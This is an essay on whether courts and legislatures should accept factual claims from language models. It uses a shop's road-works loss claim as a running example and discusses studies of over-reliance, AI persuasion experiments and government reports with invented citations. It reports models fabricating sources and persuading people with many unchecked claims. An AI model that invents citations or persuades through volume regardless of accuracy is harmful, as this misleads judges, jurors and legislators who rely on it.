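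People may prefer a model's advice to a professional's when they don't know who wrote it. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in the UK answers to 18 legal questions from lawyers and ChatGPT. Fifty people who weren't told the source rated their willingness to act on ChatGPT's advice at 7.23 out of 9, compared with 6.74 for the lawyers' advice. A second group of 78 people showed the same preference. Among another 50 people who knew the source, the ratings were 7.42 and 7.30, too close to count as a real difference.

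The experiment did not score the advice for accuracy, but one example suggests why the preference could be a problem. When a questioner misnamed a traffic law, ChatGPT repeated the wrong name, while the lawyer worked out which Act the questioner probably meant.

In experiments that compare trust with accuracy, people rely too much on language models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated how often models' answers were right, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. UC Irvine (2025) also reports a "discrimination gap", meaning that people are worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study of product research in which people using a model-based search tool tended to accept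 its first answer, even on difficult tasks where that answer was often wrong.

Judges seem much less impressed by algorithms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomized trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges who saw no score. Other studies found that judges often overrode the scores, and in one, the scores' influence declined over time.

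Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges over-rely on these tools. That is reassuring, but the tools mostly add up a few facts, such as age and criminal record, and don't write persuasive paragraphs. Laboratory experiments hint that this difference could matter. In one experiment in the review, lay people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), a language model's explained risk scores moved lay people's ratings by more than one point on a ten-point scale. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the explanations may not be the only reason for the different results.

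Expertise accounts for part of the contrast between judges and lay people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that novices tend to follow poor advice while experts discount good advice. In the paper's own experiment on personal finance, people who considered themselves experts accepted less of the AI's advice over successive decisions, although all of it was appropriate. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes gave no advice.

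Most jurors have never estimated a shop's lost sales, so the greater danger for them is probably relying too heavily on a model's estimate. An experienced commercial judge sitting without a jury may give it too little weight. Jurors can also be too skeptical. *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student study, found that mock jurors had less confidence in an expert witness once they learned that the expert had used AI. None of these experiments tested how jurors treat a chatbot's answer after hearing both sides attack and defend it.

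### A convincing statement need not be a reliable one

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can persuade people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

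The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups they compared, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

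People could barely tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the other side had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If the same is true of jurors, a false answer from a model would convince them about as often as a true one, so their feeling of being convinced would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

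A trial differs from these conversations because a juror with doubts can't question a printout, the construction company can reply, and jurors argue with one another before deciding. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but jurors usually decide much sooner. Persuasiveness doesn't show that a statement is false, since some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

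A judge could reduce the effect of a long argument on the jury by admitting the model's estimate and the data behind it but excluding the pages of argument. If the shop wants the jury to hear twelve reasons why sales would have grown by 5%, a witness should give them and answer questions about each one.

### Warning the jury

The easiest safeguard is an instruction from the judge. In November 2025 the rules committee tentatively approved a note suggesting that judges warn jurors that machine output can be wrong. According to Furman, judges would tell jurors not to assume such evidence is reliable "or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The May 2026 version, also reported by Furman, drops "or unreliable". The earlier wording was better, since some jurors may dismiss a well-tested system simply because it is AI.

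Neither version seems likely to have much effect. Springer, of a US research center on forensic statistics, describes an experiment in which experts told mock jurors about a forensic match in stronger or weaker language. Guilty verdicts stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop when the language was inconclusive. The experiment varied the expert's words, not the judge's, but it suggests jurors may not respond much to careful phrasing.

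Some jury instructions are also hard to follow. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) called it "confusing" to tell jurors that they may use a witness's earlier statement to judge credibility but not as proof of a fact. A warning about AI is simpler because it doesn't ask jurors to ignore anything, but it doesn't tell them how often the model is wrong. The judge could add that, in the validation study, the model made this claim in 80 of 100 cases where it was true and in 20 of 100 where it was false.

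*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Instructions and error rates belong to the first group. As a remedy of the second kind, the judge could have the shop present its ledgers and any comparison with other shops before the printout, so that jurors can form their own estimate first.

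### Corroboration and opposing experts

The case for requiring corroboration is mainly arithmetic. Suppose a police officer testifies that a chatbot named the defendant as the burglar, and that without this accusation the chance of guilt would be 1 in 1,000. If the chatbot was 4 times as likely to name the defendant if guilty as if innocent (a likelihood ratio of 4), the accusation raises that chance to only 0.4%. Even a ratio of 100 raises it to only about 9%. Neither figure is high enough to justify a conviction, however confident the chatbot sounded.

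Corroboration helps only if it is independent of the model and concerns the point in dispute. The ledgers don't qualify if the model read them. But if an economist's comparison with other shops used records the model never saw and had its own ratio of 4, the two ratios could be multiplied, and the 87% that was a mistake in the earlier table would be correct here. Always requiring corroboration would sometimes exclude good evidence, since a system with a tested ratio of 10,000 can be convincing alone. The requirement makes most sense for systems that nobody has tested on the question at issue.

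An opposing expert can give the jury specific reasons to discount a statement, as well as general warnings. The construction company's expert could show that the ratio falls from 4 to 1.27 once jurors know what was in the papers, so the printout deserves less weight. But a good rebuttal may not undo a persuasive answer. In the persuasion experiments, the debaters received eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

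### Exclusion under Rule 403

The judge can also exclude the printout under Rule 403, and likelihood ratios help compare the danger of misleading the jury with the printout's value. When the model has read the same papers as the witnesses, its answer should move a juror only from 63% to 68%. A juror who mistakes it for independent evidence will move to 87%. That 19-point error is almost four times the proper 5-point effect, which is a good reason to exclude the printout, particularly if the shop can call the accountant instead.

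If the model had its own source of data and a tested ratio of 4, the judge should usually admit its answer together with the test results. The company could explain the model's limits to the jury.

The rule restricts opponents too. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), which Furman cites, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Likewise, the construction company can show the jury this model's mistakes about shops like this one, but it should not be able to spend an hour on absurd mistakes by other chatbots.

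### Unequal access to models and experts

According to a statement submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), parties are unlikely to offer AI output without an expert, because anyone who took the trouble to prepare it would want the jury to give it full weight. That is plausible for a large company, but a small business that can't afford an economist may offer the output without one because it has nothing else.

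The imbalance is more serious when the richer side offers the model's statement. The construction company could pay for thousands of trial runs, a validation study and a specialist to present it, while the owner has only a chatbot subscription. Jurors may then take the lack of a rebuttal as a sign that the company's figure is sound, when the owner couldn't afford to test it. The model's error rate is the same whether or not anyone challenges it, so the judge should examine the company's study just as closely when the owner has no expert.

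Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasive AI could also help small organizations compete with richer ones. A model could help the owner find a flaw in the company's study, such as a sample that left out small-town shops, and the judge could check that flaw without trusting the model. They also warn that power may go to AI developers, who can decide what positions their models will argue for. In a lawsuit against a developer, the other side shouldn't have to depend on the developer's own model to test the developer's evidence.

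Rule 706 gives judges a partial remedy by letting them appoint a neutral expert and, in most civil cases, decide how the parties split the cost. The expert could put the owner's question and the company's question to the same model and report every answer to the jury. That expense may be reasonable for a $420,000 claim, but it would make no sense for a street vendor's $2,000 claim. In a case that small, a judge without test results should give the model's estimate little or no weight, whichever side offers it.

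## When a legislature may rely on a model's statement

A legislator can quote the shop's $420,000 figure in the debate on the compensation fund without a judge ruling on it first. Legislatures accept evidence from almost anyone and count on witnesses, staff, journalists and political opponents to object to errors. That works if somebody notices a false claim before the vote, but checking a model's answer can be much harder than repeating it.

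### How legislatures take evidence

Legislatures gather most of their evidence through committees. In the UK, a committee chooses a topic, invites written submissions from the public, and often hears witnesses in person, according to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence*. The US Congress relies more on invited witnesses. The majority party picks most of them, and members of both parties get a few minutes each to question them.

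Any member of Congress may put a witness under oath, though many committees don't. Lying under oath is perjury, and another federal law makes it a crime to lie to a committee in an investigation even without an oath. But both laws punish only people who know their statements are false, so a witness who repeats a model's wrong figure, believing it to be right, breaks neither law.

Disclosure rules have a similar limit. Witnesses from outside government must tell House committees about related federal grants and contracts, and about payments from foreign governments. These disclosures help members see why a witness might slant the testimony, but they wouldn't show that a chatbot had supplied a number. The Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, has rules closer to what is needed. In its *Guide to written evidence*, it tells contributors to give their names, say whether they are writing in a professional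 or personal capacity, support their views with evidence, and not be dishonest. Someone who cites a nonexistent study has failed to support the claim, even if the mistake was honest.

Legislators can also turn to professional researchers, such as those at the Congressional Research Service in the United States or the House of Commons Library in the UK. These offices serve members of every party, so they would quickly lose credibility if they favored one side. Before repeating the $420,000 figure, a member could ask them what is known about road works and sales.

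Speakers in a legislative debate face the fewest restraints. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, and the UK's Bill of Rights of 1689 gives members of Parliament similar protection. The main check is political, and it depends on someone, such as an opponent, asking where a figure came from. A member who can't answer looks careless.

### From one shop to shops in general

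In 1942 the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis distinguished facts about the parties to a case from legislative facts, the general facts behind law or policy. Courts use legislative facts too. In *Muller v. Oregon* (1908), the lawyer Louis Brandeis defended a limit on women's working hours with a brief of more than 100 pages, mostly extracts from reports on long hours and health. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Much of that material would not meet today's scientific standards, and nobody cross-examined the people who wrote it.

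The federal rule on judicial notice, Rule 201, still covers only facts about the parties. It would apply if a judge took notice of what a shop in the case lost because of road works, but not if the judge asked a model how road works affect shops in general.

The shop's figure is a poor legislative fact even if it is accurate. Suppose road works affect 100 shops. Ten lose $420,000 each and the other 90 lose $20,000 each, so the average loss is $60,000. The owners with the largest losses are the most likely to sue or write to a legislator, so the debate will probably feature one of those ten. The legislator could quote a correct figure that is seven times the average.

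### How closely courts check the facts behind a law

US courts barely check the evidence behind ordinary economic laws. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A court would almost certainly uphold a compensation fund even if the $420,000 were the only number anyone mentioned in the debate.

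Judges examine the evidence for a law more closely when it restricts constitutional rights. In two cases about cable television, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994 and 1997), the Supreme Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, though it still deferred heavily to Congress's predictions. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion, even though it pointed out that Congress had wrongly found that no medical school taught the method.

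Government agencies have a stricter duty. Suppose the legislature creates the fund but leaves a federal transport agency to decide how much each shop receives. Nobody elected the agency's officials, and they may use their power only for the purposes in the statute. A court can't tell whether they kept to those purposes unless they explain their decision and show what they based it on. The U.S. District Court (2026) in Washington, D.C., summarized the test in a case about teen pregnancy programs. A court may not replace an agency's judgment with its own, but the agency's action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained". An agency fails the test if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it.

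That case included citations that a model may have invented. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) canceled funding for more than 50 programs that teach young people how to prevent pregnancy and sexually transmitted infections (Langreo, 2026). It also published notices setting new conditions for future grants, including that programs promote "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works.

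The notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy. According to a declaration filed in the case, five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals. Judge Christopher Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not need to decide whether a model had produced them, because an agency can't support a policy with studies that don't exist.

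Apart from the weakness of the citations, Cooper thought that HHS had used vague terms, offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, and failed to acknowledge how far it was departing from its earlier policy. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from applying the new policy until a final ruling but did not restore the canceled grants.

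At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a milder reading of the new conditions, and Cooper refused to consider it because courts review only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. By the same logic, an agency that relied on an invented study could not defend its decision with a real study its lawyers found later.

### Invented sources in policy documents

The White House replaced sources in its "Make America Healthy Again" report after publishing it in May 2025. A commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had written the report, which is about chronic disease in children. The news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of its citations were to papers that appeared not to exist. PolitiFact instead classified four of the seven as citations to nonexistent papers and three as misrepresentations of what the cited articles had found. A reader can discover that a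 paper doesn't exist by searching for it, but has to read a real paper to discover that a report misrepresents it.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not "negate the substance of the report", according to CBS News. She referred reporters to HHS when they asked whether anyone had used AI. Within hours a new version had replaced all seven citations, five with completely different references. New errors appeared during the corrections, according to *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025). Several researchers whose real studies the report cited objected that their work didn't support its conclusions.

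An HHS spokesperson told NOTUS that the substance of the report "remains the same", which raises a further doubt. If a claim stays the same after someone replaces its source, the original source probably wasn't the reason for the claim. The claim may still be true, since other research may support it, but the reader can no longer assume that the authors started from evidence.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the same doubt about a report by the consulting firm Deloitte. The Australian government had paid about $290,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations. According to Fortune (2025), it cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge noticed the errors and alerted the media. In an email later released by the Department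 of Employment and Workplace Relations, a senior official forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an explanation and assurance by the end of the day. Deloitte gave a partial refund and produced a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a version of GPT-4o and kept the same recommendations.

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a report it wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador on the shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, found that the report attached real researchers' names to fake studies. Such citations are harder to spot because someone who looks up the names will find real people working in the right field.

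The same province had already had trouble with its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities that cost more than $755,000. In September 2025 the broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the plan's sources did not exist (Price, 2025, *Newfoundland’s 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don’t Exist*). One was *Schoolyard Games*, a made-up 2008 film that a University of Victoria style guide used to show students how to format a citation (Plagiarism Today, 2025, *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources*). A model trained on that guide could easily repeat the example without any sign that it was fictional.

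The education minister, Bernard Davis, called the idea that AI had written the plan "preposterous", according to the local radio station VOCM (2025). The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that, after a change of government, the education department called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable. But a spokesperson for the new premier said the government was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*.

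Davis also argued that the plan remained credible because only 15 of its 450 sources, about 3%, were false. The percentage matters less than which recommendations depended on those 15 and whether anyone had checked the other 435. A low percentage also means a reader must check more sources to find a false one. Someone who looks up 30 of the 450 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Looking up 60, which might take a clerk a day or two, raises the chance to about 89%.

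Australia had another case in August 2026. The government had published a report on age-checking technology to support its ban on social media for children under 16. Most of the report describes its own tests, but one chapter cites academic articles on newer methods. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, someone pointed out at least two apparently invented citations, and *The Guardian* then found errors in six citations, according to Týden's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). A spokesperson for the organization behind the report first denied any use of AI. He later conceded that the organization had used ChatGPT to rewrite and shorten some paragraphs, but still denied that ChatGPT had produced the citations.

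The bad citations don't discredit the tests, which don't depend on them. The citations also can't have led parliament to pass the ban, which it did in 2024, before the report came out. To show that invented evidence affected a law, a critic has to find the claim it supported and show that legislators relied on that claim.

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in 2026. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) includes South Africa among five cases in which AI errors embarrassed a government. *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* (Malisa-van der Walt, 2026) argues that the revised draft has to win back the public's trust.

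People outside the responsible government or firm were able to find most of these errors because the documents were public. The denials in Newfoundland and in the age-checking case also show that an official's assurance that nobody used AI is weak evidence, since the official may not know what staff or contractors did.

If a report states that road works cut nearby sales by 30% and cites nothing, a reader has no source to check. Nobody knows how many uncited numbers from language models have reached legislators before a vote.

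### Chatbots in submissions and debates

Committees that accept submissions from the public have little defense against false ones. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* describes a submission to an Australian joint committee that had to be withdrawn because it included false, AI-generated information about a third party. Senator Richard Colbeck questioned whether committee staff had the capacity to check everything they receive. The harm can be serious because parliamentary privilege generally protects evidence that a committee publishes, so anyone it defames may be unable to sue.

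A later Australian inquiry, into misinformation about climate change and energy, received 247 submissions. *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) reports that some of them cited wind farms and articles that don't exist. The Australian Senate lets people ask it not to publish their submissions. That protects whistleblowers, but it also hides the citations from the outsiders who would be most likely to check them. Committee staff should therefore check the citations in confidential submissions first.

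Members of parliament can submit bad references too. In August 2025 Frank Pangallo, a member of South Australia's parliament, gave a committee references for his claims about a harmful algal bloom and invited government agencies to review them. A speaker quoted by the Parliament of South Australia (2025) described extensive searches by the agencies' experts. The Premier of South Australia, a political opponent, accused Pangallo of presenting "actual fake documents". According to the premier's press release, another document was about the effect of algal blooms on desalination plants and "not the other way round". A committee can settle such a dispute without establishing whether a chatbot was involved, by checking whether each document exists and reading it to see whether it supports the claim.

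Some uses of a chatbot don't require it to be right. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and read by software that imitated his voice, to demonstrate what the technology could do. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism for saying that he used chatbots for a second opinion, for example to ask whether he should think the complete opposite. A good counterargument is useful even when it comes from a chatbot, as long as he checks its facts. Sandle (2026), in *AI arrives in Parliament*, expects the debate about Swedish lawmakers and chatbots to spread to Canada and elsewhere.

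Parliaments have published advice on AI, mainly about using it in their own work. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Guidelines on the Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) drew on suggestions from parliaments around the world. The UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members* is for members and staff who want to use AI safely. But an aide could use a secure, approved chatbot, keep confidential documents out of it, and still give a legislator an invented number. Legislatures also need a standard for when a model's statement can support a factual claim.

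### A standard for citing a model

The standard should apply to anyone who gives a model as the source of a fact in a policy debate, including members, witnesses and officials. It has five steps:

1. If the model's claim has an underlying source, read the source and cite it instead of the model.
2. If it doesn't, publish the exact prompt, the model version, any attached documents and every attempt.
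3. Give the model's measured error rate on that kind of question, or state that nobody has measured it.
4. Show how the answer changes when the prompt comes from the other side of the debate.
5. Name a person who has checked all this, will answer questions about the claim, and will correct it if it is wrong.

The first step would have prevented most of the invented citations above, because anyone who tried to read the cited papers would have found that they don't exist. For a legislator who wants to quote the $420,000, the same step means checking the shop's ledgers, which support only the $350,000 fall in sales.

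If the legislator asks a model about road works in general, the first step may remove the need for the model. Suppose the model's answer is that closures usually cut nearby sales by 30%, and it cites four studies. An aide finds that one doesn't exist and that the other three report falls of 5%, 12% and 30%. The legislator should cite those three studies instead of the model's summary, which matches only the highest figure.

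The second step is awkward for the legislator, who got the $420,000 figure from the shop, because the owner would have to hand over the same record that a court would want. If the owner refuses, or can't remember how many attempts there were, the legislator shouldn't use the figure. A legislator who asks the model directly can publish all the answers.

For the third step, a legislature needs a slightly different measurement from a court. A judge needs to know how wrong the model is likely to be about the shop in the case. The size of a compensation fund depends on the total for all shops, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the model's estimate is $100,000 too high for one shop and $100,000 too low for the next, the estimate of their combined loss is still correct. But if the model overestimates every loss by 20%, the legislature will set aside $120 million when $100 million would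 have been enough. A validation study for the fund should therefore report the average error with its sign, as well as the typical size of the errors. If officials also use the model to decide what each shop receives, errors about individual shops matter too.

The legislature's research service could run such a study with tax records from past road works and publish the results. Until someone does, the legislator has to admit that the model's error rate on this question is unknown. Many speakers would rather leave out the model's number than admit that, which would often be a good result.

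The fourth step is a swap test like the one in the shop's lawsuit, which an aide can run easily. If the typical answer is a 30% fall in sales for a supporter of the fund and 18% for an opponent, the legislator should quote both figures. Asking models from other developers may also reveal a slant that affects both sides equally.

Under the fifth step, the person named should have read the sources or seen the full record before anyone uses the claim. A name alone isn't enough, since Davis answered for the Education Accord in public without knowing how the errors had happened. The person named also shouldn't be able to blame the model, as the government tried to do in the dispute over canceled grants.

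After following these steps, the legislator would probably give a less dramatic speech: "This shop's sales fell by $350,000 while its street was closed. We don't yet know how much of that the closure caused, and I have asked the tax authority for figures on other shops."

Someone who uses a chatbot to translate a letter or edit an account of their own experience shouldn't have to follow the standard, because the person is still the source of the facts. Small organizations that can't afford validation studies can still cite their sources, save their prompts and name a responsible person at almost no cost, and the standard's third step lets them say that nobody has measured the error rate.

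A committee could adopt the standard in its rules and decline to publish submissions that don't meet it. To help its staff, it could also require a link to each source or a copy of the relevant page. Most of the work would then fall to the person making the claim, who should already have the source open.

### Looser or stricter than a court?

One can reasonably argue for asking less of legislators than of the shop in its lawsuit. A legislature hears from many people, can reverse its decisions, and often has to act before good data exist. Legislators already rely on anecdotes, letters from constituents and lobbyists' estimates, so it might seem odd to require an error rate for a model when nobody requires one for a trade association. If the standard is too strict, members may also stop admitting that they used a model.

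The comparison with a lobbyist is only partly right. A committee usually knows who a lobbyist works for, can call the lobbyist back to explain an estimate, and can remember later if the estimate was wrong. It can do none of this with the owner's printout unless someone supplies the record and takes responsibility for the claim.

Hearing from many people also protects a committee less when they share a source. If 50 people give an inquiry the same 30% estimate of the road works' effect because they asked the same chatbot, the committee has only one estimate. Campaigners can do this deliberately by generating submissions that appear to come from unconnected citizens. The Australian Senate included this practice, known as astroturfing, in the terms of reference for its climate misinformation inquiry. Publishing the prompts and model versions would help a committee notice when estimates that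 seem separate come from the same source.

One argument for holding legislatures to a stricter standard than courts is that their decisions can involve much more money. If a court accepts $420,000 when the true loss was $210,000, one company overpays by $210,000. If a legislature applies the $420,000 figure to 2,000 shops whose average loss was $60,000, it sets aside $840 million when $120 million would have been enough. It can repeal the law later, but it will rarely get the money back, and the shops receiving it will lobby to keep the fund.

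The people who pay may also have no chance to test the figure. In court, the construction company can demand the owner's records and hire an expert to question the model. If the legislature pays for the fund with a levy on construction companies, those companies can write to the committee or lobby their representatives, but they have no right to see the prompt. A later lawsuit is unlikely to help, because courts defer heavily to legislatures on economic questions.

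A legislature should be more willing than a court to listen to a weak or untested claim, because it needs to find out which problems deserve investigation. It should be at least as strict as a court about disclosure, because nobody else can compel it. The more a decision depends on the model, the more testing the legislature should require.

| Use of the model's statement | What the legislature should require |
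|---|---|
| Suggesting a question or an argument | Nothing special, provided that someone checks any facts in it |
| Supporting a claim in a debate or submission | All five steps, although the speaker may state that the error rate is unknown |
| Setting an amount in a law or budget | All five steps, a measured error rate, and a check by the research service against data that the model didn't supply |

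The $420,000 figure could meet the first requirement today. A legislator could fairly say that a shop owner has complained of heavy losses and ask whether other shops have had the same experience.

If businesses might close before the research service can finish its work, the legislature could create a small one-year fund and pay shops according to the drop in sales in their own records. That rule would overpay some shops whose sales would have fallen anyway, but the claims would provide data on hundreds of closures, which the legislature could use to set the permanent amount.
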